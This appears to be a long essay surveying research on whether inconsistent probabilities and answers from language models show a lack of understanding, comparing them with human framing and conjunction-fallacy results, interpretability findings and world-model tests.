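The models in Potash's study wrote out their probabilities. A researcher can also read a probability directly from a model by looking at how likely it is to produce "yes" as its next word. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared the two methods on the open model Qwen3.8-27B. It also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text.

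Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, a hypothesis might follow from a premise, contradict it, or do neither. The researchers asked the models separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to one, but their sum was off by an average of 0.064 for Jev. For Qwen, the average error was 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out and 0.293 when the researchers took them from its next-word probabilities.

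The two methods also erred in opposite directions. By next-word probability, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When it wrote its probabilities out, it rejected both in only 10 pairs and accepted both in 47. Some of a model's measured incoherence therefore depends on how researchers extract its probabilities. Li and colleagues ran Qwen with reasoning off, and they cite another study in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to almost exactly 1.

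Jev's probabilities were more coherent with two possibilities than with three. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and people's estimates often add up to more than one too. When Li and colleagues asked it to choose among the labels in a single question, the probabilities always added up to one, but only because the system scales them that way. Variation between repeats of the same question accounted for little of Jev's incoherence. Wording might account for more, since its answers to two phrasings of the same negative statement differed by 0.060, about as much as the violation itself.

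Developers usually test such models for calibration, which requires, for example, that about 70% of the events given a probability of 70% happen. Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence on individual items, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Calibration and coherence together don't guarantee knowledge either. Li and colleagues describe a system that gives every label a probability of 1/3 and every negated label 2/3. It would pass all their coherence checks without using any information about the item. It would also be perfectly calibrated, since one in three statements that a label applies is true.

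Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to estimate, from the internal states of 12 open models, the probability each model assigns to a statement being true. These probabilities typically needed adjustments of only 0.015 to 0.062 to become coherent. The classifiers learned from statements labelled true, false or neither, so some of this coherence may come from the classifiers and not from the models.

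### From probabilities to decisions

A model could give coherent probabilities but make decisions that don't follow from them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models for this, using 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment went. Each model answered 16 prompts per case, three about how likely the event was and 13 that called for a decision.

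Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. If a bet wins r points when the event happens and loses 1 point otherwise, a player who wants the highest expected score should accept when p × r > 1 − p, that is, when

p > 1/(r + 1).

With r = 2, the player should accept whenever the event is more than 33.3% likely. Smolin and Wilder also expressed the same threshold in two other ways, by telling the models to act if the probability was at least 33.3%, or by telling them that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm.

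Weaker models treated the three versions differently, and often needed a higher probability before they would act when the choice was a bet. In the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, these framing effects had largely disappeared, and its decisions changed close to the thresholds in the instructions. (Smolin and Wilder note that caution about betting need not be irrational.)

They also estimated a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions stayed accurate for a framing, or an area, that the researchers had left out when fitting the method. A single stated probability predicted answers over 90% as well as all the other answers together. This is good evidence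 that the probabilities these models state are related to how they decide. However, the test doesn't check whether the beliefs are true, so a model that was consistently wrong about kidney disease would be just as predictable.

Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times and give several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for one case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So even if each conversation is coherent in itself, answers from two conversations can conflict because the model reached different conclusions, and a trader betting against both answers would still profit.

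### Consistency as a training signal

Researchers would like to use consistency to train models on questions without agreed answers, such as whether insects are conscious. People who disagree about the answer can still agree that a model should give the same answer to two wordings of the question. In a preliminary experiment that a colleague reposted on LessWrong, Caspar Oesterheld tested whether this kind of consistency correlates with competence.

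The models scored critiques on conceptual topics. Oesterheld made 398 slightly reworded versions of the critiques and measured how far a model's average score changed between the original and the reworded version. Oesterheld then divided this change by how much the model's scores varied across the dataset, so that a model couldn't do well just by giving everything the same score. The measure of competence was how well the model ranked the critiques against each other.

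Across 32 models, inconsistency and ranking error had a correlation of 0.38, or 0.19 with one extreme outlier included. General ability could explain a correlation of this size, and the colleague expects that it explains much of it. Comparing a model with itself avoids this problem. Oesterheld gave GPT-5 Nano 116 different combinations of prompt and temperature, and found a correlation of 0.24. That is unlikely to be chance, but differences in consistency account for only about 6% of the differences in competence. For Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was 0.03. Choosing the most consistent prompt would therefore have improved judgement little. The correlations are at least in the hoped-for direction, unlike in the comparison where more self-consistent models repeated more clinical mistakes.

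### Understanding defined as resistance to Dutch books

Dragonevskiy proposes betting against a model to settle whether it understands a set of words. The idea comes from the philosophical view that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it permits. Someone who understands "higher than" should see that if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. If a model's probabilities are inconsistent with such inferences, a trader can profit by betting against it.

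The trader's profit is

Σ xᵢ(wᵢ − qᵢ).

Here qᵢ is the model's probability for statement i, and wᵢ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The trader buys xᵢ bets on statement i, where a negative xᵢ means selling, and the sizes of all the bets can total at most 1. A model understands the words to degree (k, ε) if no trader who bets on at most k related statements can guarantee a profit above ε. With prices of 0.60 and 0.50, a trader who sells half a bet on each statement always makes 0.05, so the model meets this definition at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.04.

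The limit k is there because checking a large set of statements for full coherence is computationally intractable in general, for people as well as machines. Dragonevskiy concludes that any real system can understand only to some degree.

Dragonevskiy also proves that next-word training can favour incoherence. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write in a formal style 60% of the time, and those who deny it write in a casual style 60% of the time. The best possible predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 0.60 in a formal context and 0.40 in a casual one. A trader can buy a bet on the claim at 0.40, sell it at 0.60 and keep the difference. More data or a larger model would not help, since no predictor can do better on this text.

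Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor has made no mistake, since style is evidence about who is writing, but points out that when a user picks a style or a language for a question, the choice is not evidence of whether the claim is true. The proof covers only next-word training, and the further training that chat models receive might reduce the problem.

The first experiment tested four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to drop the project if the typical guaranteed profit was below 0.05 in all four, and it was 0.024 or less in each. A closer look at the data then showed larger profits from asking the same question in two formats, yes/no in Russian and true/false in English. These profits averaged 0.15 for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.06 for Qwen2.5-7B.

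The 7B model had a typical score of 0.00 on questions about capital cities and 0.43 on questions about which of two mountains is higher. Dragonevskiy says the model understands "capital of" but not "higher than". A simpler explanation is that it doesn't know the heights of the mountains. A person who had to guess might also answer differently on two occasions, while knowing what "higher" means.

The smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.00 on both relations, so by this definition it understands more than the 7B model does. A later check weakened that conclusion by showing that both models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for nearly everything. A model that is certain about every statement can get a near-perfect coherence score, as long as its certainties don't conflict.

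Dragonevskiy then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to leave the trader no profit, alongside ordinary training on true and false statements. The typical profit from a statement and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four training runs, the model lost accuracy as it became coherent, and its answers to questions about chains of comparisons were no better than guesses. Some collapsed models gave everything a probability of 0.5, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but no longer matched the facts.

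Adding a penalty for wrong probabilities on known facts mostly prevented this. In ten new runs, the profit from negations fell to 0.0015, and the profit from comparing formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 for models trained on the facts alone. The penalty alone did not improve agreement between formats, so that improvement came from the trader. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without the coherence training, a difference well within the variation between runs. Like Paleka and colleagues' corrected forecaster, coherence training made the probabilities agree without making them detectably more accurate. With a 7B model and the same settings, one run in four still collapsed.

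A coherent but false set of beliefs would qualify as understanding under this definition. Dragonevskiy accepts this, using the example of a flat-earther whose beliefs all fit together and who therefore can't lose money to a trader relying on logic alone. A flat-earther who draws all the right conclusions from "the Earth is flat" does seem to understand the words. Such a person lacks knowledge of the Earth, but Dragonevskiy claims only that coherence is necessary for knowledge, not that it is enough.

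Dragonevskiy counts an uninformative model, one that gives every statement a probability of 0.5, as coherent. That is true for pairs of statements, but larger groups can reveal incoherence, as the "but" check does, so raising k makes the test more demanding. Raising k would not expose a fault in Li and colleagues' system, which gives every label 1/3 and every negated label 2/3, because those probabilities are coherent however many of the statements the trader combines. The definition therefore counts that system as understanding the labels perfectly, even though it doesn't read the items.

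A model can also meet the definition while getting a word's meaning wrong. Suppose a model took "higher than" to mean "lower than" everywhere. If A is lower than B and B is lower than C, then A is lower than C, so all its inferences about height would still be valid, and a trader who used only logic could not profit from them. To find the error, someone would have to ask the model a factual question, such as whether Everest is higher than a particular hill.

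## Do people pass the same consistency checks?

A trader could profit from people's inconsistent choices too. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 students to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 students the two combinations with the amounts already added up, all of them chose the better one.

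### Choices that change with the wording

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing problem concerns a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. They asked 152 students to choose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students saw the same programmes described by the number of deaths, so that the certain option became "400 people will die", and only 22% chose it. If the two groups were alike, between 50% and 94% of people would change their choice with the wording. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

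The two versions may not mean quite the same thing. "200 people will be saved" might suggest that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will. This is the problem of faulty paraphrases again, but that objection is harder to raise against a game that Tversky and Kahneman offered with a one-in-ten chance of playing for real money. Players had a 75% chance of going out at once with nothing. Before the game started, they had to choose whether staying in would get them $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. Of 85 people, 74% chose the $30. Overall, this is a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When the researchers put it that way to 81 other people, only 42% chose the $30.

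These rates can't be compared with language models' mismatch rates, because Tversky and Kahneman looked for problems that would produce reversals, while Faghih and colleagues paraphrased whole benchmarks. The nearest counterpart is Smolin and Wilder's experiment, in which weaker models also changed their decisions when a threshold became a bet, but the strongest model mostly didn't.

### The conjunction fallacy

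"A and B" can't be more probable than A alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman tested this rule with a sketch of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, majored in philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most (85%) chose the second, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

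Tversky and Kahneman then tried to get people to obey the rule, with mixed success. Another of their problems, about a health survey, asked how many men had had a heart attack and how many were both over 55 and had had one.

| Version | People | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linda, choice between two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Linda, "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
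| Linda, choice of which statement to bet on | 60 | 56% |
| Linda, rated by graduate students who had taken statistics courses | 64 | 36% |
| Health survey, in percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Health survey, in percentages, with the share over 55 asked as well | 159 | 31% |
| Health survey, "how many of the 100 participants" | 117 | 25% |
| Health survey, with both changes | 360 | 11% |

Experts made the same mistake about their own subject. When physicians ranked the likely symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lung, most ranked "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than "partial paralysis". Across five such problems, an average of 91% made this mistake. Of the 62 physicians who answered a question about whether they had taken "partial paralysis" to mean that symptom alone, 60 said they had not.

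The errors were systematic. One group ranked the statements about Linda by probability, and another group of students ranked them by how well they fitted her. The two rankings were almost the same (a correlation of 0.98). Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people answer an easier question about resemblance instead of the one about probability.

People can also apply a concept correctly in one task and break its rules in another. In 1980, 72% of 93 people surveyed by Tversky and Kahneman thought the tennis champion Björn Borg was more likely to lose the first set of a Wimbledon final but win the match than to lose the first set. Tversky and Kahneman gave 56 other people imaginary results and asked which descriptions fitted each one. Nearly all of them marked every result correctly, so they understood that "lose the first set" also covered matches that Borg went on to lose. This looks much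 like the "potemkin understanding" of Mancoridis and colleagues, although different people did the two tasks.

### Counting people instead of judging probabilities

The health survey suggests that people do better when they count cases, but each person in that study answered both questions and could compare them. In later work that gave the questions about Linda to separate groups, people made the error again even with counts. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" caused the error. "We invited friends and colleagues" means everyone in either group, and people might read "bank tellers and feminists" the same way.

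Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to run joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports how many of 100 people like Linda each group of participants thought would fit a description.

| Average estimate out of 100 | One unrelated item | No other items | Five other items, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
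| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The clearer phrase "and are" removed the error when people had no other items to judge, as Hertwig had predicted. The error returned when the list included other items, as Kahneman had predicted on the theory that comparing items makes people think in stereotypes. A similar problem about a man called James produced no error in the version with one unrelated item. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the experiments in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, they found the error for Linda but not for James, and found no support for the idea that an ambiguous "and"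 explains it. So counting helps mainly when it lets someone see that one group lies inside the other.

Most checks on language models ask each question in a separate conversation, which is closer to asking separate groups of people than to asking one person twice. When Tversky and Kahneman tested people under those conditions, doctoral students in decision science ranked the statements about Linda much as beginners did, so statistical training hardly helped.

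### Recalling a pair backwards

People do much better than fine-tuned language models at reversing what they have learned, at least with pairs of words. In the standard experiment, they study a list of pairs, then see one word of each pair and try to recall the other. In *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, Kahana reviewed the early studies and found that the vast majority showed no significant difference between recalling the right-hand word from the left-hand one and the reverse. One exception is *Associative Asymmetry in S-R vs R-S Recall of Double-Function Lists*, where every word appeared in two pairs, once on each side, and backward recall was significantly poorer.

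Equal scores don't show that people store a pair as a single record, since two separate links could be equally strong. A better test is to ask people about the same pair in both directions. Caplan and colleagues (2006) report that success in one direction predicts success in the other nearly as well as it predicts success on a repeat of the same question. Aenugu and Huber caution that some of this agreement could arise because people with good memories do well on every test. *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* reports that for pairs of words related in meaning, the forward and backward links can change separately. Human memory may therefore hold some pairs as one record and others as two separate links.

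GPT-3, by contrast, almost never reversed facts it had learned in one order. But the comparison is not quite fair, because someone in a memory experiment sees both words together and usually answers soon afterwards. That is more like a language model having the fact in its prompt, and GPT-3 had little trouble reversing facts it was given that way.

People also lose the symmetry when the material is longer than a pair. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found that people recalled groups of three words and longer lists better forwards than backwards. A national anthem is a long list of this kind, so people would probably share GPT-4's trouble with recalling the preceding line. The failure to name Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son has no obvious human parallel.

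### Rules that people accept and don't apply

Studies of if-then reasoning provide evidence similar to the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman cite work by Philip Johnson-Laird and Peter Wason in which people who made mistakes when checking abstract if-then statements often succeeded when the subject was familiar. Checking such a statement fully requires the contrapositive. Suppose the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. A card showing an odd number might have a vowel on the back, which would break the rule, but it is easy to overlook that card. If the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, most of us would think to check what a 16-year-old is drinking.

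GPT-5.4-mini got most of its simple logic questions right but also had trouble with contrapositives. The comparison is only approximate, because a person checking cards has to decide what evidence to look for, while the model had to say what followed from two premises.

Familiar material makes people worse at applying the conjunction rule. They generally accept the rule in the abstract, then break it when the details of a story suggest a different answer. De Leeuw and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4o, whose addition got much worse when the symbols for the digits spelled out an everyday question. In both cases, the meaning of the material interferes with applying a rule that doesn't depend on it.

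### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers make mistakes. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim", and someone who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses has run out of working memory but still knows the grammar. Similarly, a person who can't add two 75-digit numbers in their head may still know how to add.

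The distinction between performance and competence could excuse any failure, so it needs tests. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes two from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on something, so they did expect unsupported things to fall. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words but never the grammar. Removing the obstacle revealed the babies' knowledge and made it more likely that Nim really lacked the ability to learn a language.

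Firestone draws three rules from research on image recognition:

- Give machines human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make a network take a cat for a dog, while people see no change at all. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the network, the changes needed to fool it became visible, and fooled people who saw the picture briefly.
- Give people the machine's limits. Networks label some patterns of visual noise as "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until one learns that they must choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the network more often than chance.
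- Fit the task to each. Networks seemed to lack the sharp threshold below which people can no longer recognise a small piece of a picture, but the pieces had been ones that suited people. With pieces chosen for the network, the threshold appeared.

Some differences between people and models remain. In one problem, people learned from six examples to tell whether two shapes were the same, while one type of image-recognition network could not learn to do so from a million.

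For consistency checks, these rules would mean giving a model roughly the memory that people have of their earlier answers, or stopping people from looking back at theirs. Both should have similar time to think. A fair check also can't use the Linda problem, because it almost certainly appears many times, along with the right answer, in any large collection of text. Firestone's list doesn't include using identical instructions, which can even be misleading, since the same words may set people and models different tasks. Another risk is scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, a habit that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation."

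### The same questions for people and GPT-5

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, tried to meet several of these conditions. They took the answers of 553 Americans who, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, had each given 78 probabilities for Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning various states and combinations of states. They then ran GPT-5 on the same questions once for each participant. In each run, the model was given that participant's age, sex, education and home state, the original instructions, and only the seven most recent questions and answers.

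| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated "A and B" above A or above B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors that were above both | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Rated "A or B" below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those errors that were below both | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Event and its opposite: average distance of the total from 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Four combinations of two events: average distance of the total from 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |

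GPT-5 was far more coherent. It put Trump 84 points ahead in Montana and Biden 39 points ahead in Michigan, so its coherence did not come from giving 50% to everything. It also favoured Trump in Georgia, which Biden won, so it was not simply recalling the result. Its error rates were lower still when Imannezhad and colleagues asked about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates.

Some of the gap probably comes from the set-up. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 was asked about Biden in Ohio, it could see its answer about Trump in Ohio and only had to subtract it from 100. People also answered those questions in one block, but they used a slider, and it is harder to remember a slider's position than to read a number. Although the instructions asked for a first impression, GPT-5's reasoning was set to the default, medium, so it could work on each answer before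 giving it. This may matter a lot, since *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* reports that extended reasoning greatly improves how well models draw conclusions from evidence. Even a one-point excess counted as an error, so small slips with the slider would have added to the human total.

Even so, the people's errors are too large to be mainly slips. Exactly one of the four combinations must occur, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The total can't be negative, so it can be too low by at most 1. An average distance of 1.25 therefore means that most people's totals were much too high. Someone who answered 50% to all four would have a total of 2, which is off by 1.

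The errors also had a different structure. People who often overrated "A and B" were no more likely than others to underrate "A or B" (a correlation of 0.03), while across GPT-5's runs the two errors went together almost perfectly (0.97). Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that one mechanism produces both, though they allow that the correlation may be a side effect of GPT-5's low error rates. The addition rule could be that mechanism. It requires

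p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B),

so if GPT-5 kept to it while setting p(A and B) 3 points above p(A), its answer for "A or B" would have to be 3 points below p(B). Each error of one kind would bring an equal error of the other kind, which would also explain why the two rates are almost identical. GPT-5 would then be breaking one law of probability in the course of obeying another.

Earlier models looked more like people. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus, 2023) tested three GPT models on 61 problems for which a theory of human reasoning predicts the typical answer, right or wrong. GPT-3 gave the predicted answer to 59% of them, GPT-3.5 to 77% and GPT-4 to 75%. Koralus suggests that models may learn human mistakes from human text as they improve. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) found that GPT-4's judgments about which of two arguments was stronger mostly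 matched people's, but were the opposite for one type of argument, where adding a less relevant premise makes people less convinced.

Newer reasoning models differ from people in how much their answers vary. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) had 25 to 30 people judge how likely each of 210 conclusions was, and none of eight reasoning models reproduced the spread of their answers. However, much of that spread is disagreement between people, while asking one model 30 times measures only how much that model varies. A direct comparison would require asking the same person repeatedly.

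### Noticing a contradiction

People often concede the error when they see that they have contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman discussed the symptom questions with 24 physicians, mostly hospital residents, who had made the conjunction error. The physicians did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Students conceded less readily, and one who did accept the conjunction rule explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." When 58 students read an argument for each answer about Linda, 65% preferred the argument for the wrong answer, which was that she resembles a feminist more than a bank teller.

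Models also do better when they are given both questions together. GPT-4 broke the rule for opposites less often when Fluri and colleagues had it answer both at once. GPT-4o seemed to recognise that its own rhymes didn't rhyme. Neither result shows whether a model would fix the wrong answer if someone pointed out the conflict, or just agree with that person.

The larger difference may be that a physician can remember the embarrassment of a mistake, while an ordinary conversation leaves a model's weights unchanged. The model starts the next conversation with the same tendencies unless software carries the correction over. But people also have trouble applying what they learn when a problem is presented differently. People who had taken statistics courses made fewer errors than those who hadn't when the two statements about Linda appeared side by side, but there was almost no difference between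 the groups when the statements were scattered through a longer list.

If those physicians understand the word "and", and the students who misjudged Borg's chances understand what it is to lose a set, then understanding can't require perfect consistency. If it did, hardly anyone would understand anything, and the word would be no use for telling people and models apart. Some kinds of inconsistency may still count against understanding more than others. People's mistakes about Linda follow a widely shared stereotype, so other people can anticipate them. A model that can name a man's mother but can't name her son makes a mistake that few people would think to check for.

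## Do inconsistent answers show that a model does not understand?

The argument that they do has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone who understands a subject gives matching answers to equivalent questions about it.
2. Language models often give conflicting answers to equivalent questions.
3. Therefore, language models do not understand the subjects they answer questions about.

People contradict themselves too, so the first premise has to allow exceptions. A more plausible version is that people who understand a subject usually give consistent answers, and that when they don't, there is some other explanation, such as a lapse of memory. The argument then depends on how often a model contradicts itself and on whether something other than a lack of understanding explains the contradictions.

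Critics of language models often reason this way. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) cites Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who have collected models' mistakes as signs that the models lack understanding. But some researchers think that even a perfectly consistent model would not understand if it were trained only on text. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe this view in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. Its supporters believe that such a model learns the form of language but not its meaning, because it has no experience of the world. For example, people connect the word "tickle" with a sensation, which a model has never had.

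People who think language models understand cite how well the models write and perform on benchmarks. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

Consistency matters most to people who accept good answers as evidence of understanding unless the model got them by a shortcut. In an example from Mitchell and Krakauer, BERT had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, since someone who stole a car at 17 should not be denied full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony." It did almost as well as people on the test, but researchers then noticed that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they removed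 these hints, BERT did no better than guessing. The argument from inconsistency is convincing here because the failure showed how BERT had been getting its right answers.

### What theories of understanding require

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people's abilities to understand different sentences are linked. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this systematicity. The philosopher Gareth Evans had proposed a similar principle, the generality constraint, in a book published in 1982. Under this principle, someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F.

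Both principles concern which thoughts a person can have, not which ones the person believes, so a model could satisfy both and still contradict itself. GPT-4 often failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, but that doesn't suggest it would have had trouble following the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise".

Fodor and Pylyshyn applied systematicity to inference as well. They thought it would be strange for a mind to infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Systematicity of inference is much closer to what a consistency check tests, and GPT-5.4-mini's trouble with contrapositives could count as a violation. But people have trouble with them too, so even human inference is only roughly systematic in this sense.

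Evans's reason for the generality constraint is more demanding than the constraint itself. He held that thinking that *a* is F and thinking that *a* is G both draw on a single ability, the ability to think about *a*. Answers alone can't show whether a model has one such ability or several that happen to agree. If Wang and Sun are right that the reversal curse is a binding problem, a model could still lack that single ability after extra training made its answers consistent.

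The view that understanding is a grasp of connections gives the argument more support. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) traces this view through several philosophers, including Jonathan Kvanvig, who describes understanding as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. On this view, someone who doesn't see that two questions are equivalent has missed a link and to that extent fails to understand.

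A person can miss one connection in a subject and still grasp hundreds of others. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that understanding comes in degrees and is compatible with a good deal of error. Copernicus understood the planets better than earlier astronomers did, although he wrongly thought their motions were built from circles. Dragonevskiy defines understanding in terms of guaranteed betting losses, and this definition also allows for degrees. If these views are right, a contradiction shows that a model understands less than its other answers suggest, but the model may still understand something.

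### Several mechanisms in one model

Beckmann and Queloz look inside networks for a grasp of connections, and distinguish three kinds of understanding. One of these, conceptual understanding, links different descriptions of the same thing. Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they raised this activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Matching answers cannot provide such direct evidence of a common meaning behind different expressions.

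State-of-the-world understanding links things to facts about them, including facts that change. A small model called Othello-GPT learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves, yet researchers could read the contents of every square from its internal activity. When they altered the internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means that the count returns to 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%. It had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. For each possible answer c to a + b, it computes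 roughly

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

added up over five values of k. Every term is at its highest when c is right, while a wrong answer that scores well for one value of k scores badly for others. The formula depends only on the sum of a and b, so a network that follows it can't give different answers to a + b and b + a.

Large models combine such mechanisms with memorised text and rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. They cite studies of syllogisms in which a circuit in the model followed the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the content often overrode it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if the premises were absurd.

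A serious objection to the argument from inconsistency is that a model may have a mechanism that handles a problem properly and still answer wrongly because other mechanisms override it. Naganna and colleagues' arithmetic experiment also suggests this, since copying activity from a successful calculation corrected most of the failed ones. However, the copied activity may only have carried over the finished answer.

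However, a model's answer depends on all of its mechanisms together. If others often outweigh the good mechanism, users can't rely on the model to apply it. Beckmann and Queloz accept this. They argue that even broad success doesn't reveal which mechanisms produced it, so models don't yet deserve the trust we give to people who reason from a few unifying principles. They think people, unlike models, can override their own rules of thumb. That difference may be smaller than they suggest, since most of the students who read the correct argument about Linda still preferred the wrong one.

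### When a failure has another explanation

A model may also give inconsistent answers because it fails to retrieve information it has stored, as people sometimes do with familiar names. This explanation fits GPT-5, since reasoning removed most of the gap between its forward and reversed recall.

A failure to retrieve stored knowledge doesn't explain the inconsistent answers of the models that Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned on facts about invented people. As far as anyone could tell, these models had stored nothing they could retrieve in the reverse direction. But they could reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they lacked particular pieces of knowledge, not the general ability to see that "A is B" implies "B is A".

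Other contradictions come from faults in the test. Loose paraphrases seem to cause much of GPT-4.1's instability on school mathematics, and an unstated logical convention may cause some of GPT-5.4's errors about "all" and "some". A defender of language models can therefore dispute many published failure rates, but only one study at a time, and some results can't be dismissed this way. Flawed wording does not explain why a model would get a sum right in all ten attempts in one order and wrong in all ten in the other.

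One could also accept that the contradictions are real but argue that understanding is partial and local. A model might understand addition but not contrapositives. *Understanding Understanding* proposes a framework that people apply by choosing a set of questions, answers and explanations, so a system could do well on one set and badly on another. This reply seems right, and it means that failure on one subject does not settle whether a model understands the others.

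It also has a drawback, because it applies to success as well. A high benchmark score would then be evidence of understanding only for questions like those in the benchmark. And if a model's understanding is so local that it covers one wording of a question and not another, we can hardly call it understanding, since we expect someone who understands a subject to cope with cases they haven't seen. One way to test how local it is would be to change the task slightly and see whether the model can still do it.

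### A city learned from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them through a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the models were trained to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with distances randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

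All three models scored very well on the usual measures. The direction they rated most likely was legal almost 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes between new pairs of points were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

A legal next move is weak evidence that a model has an internal map of the game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. On a board with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the position, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

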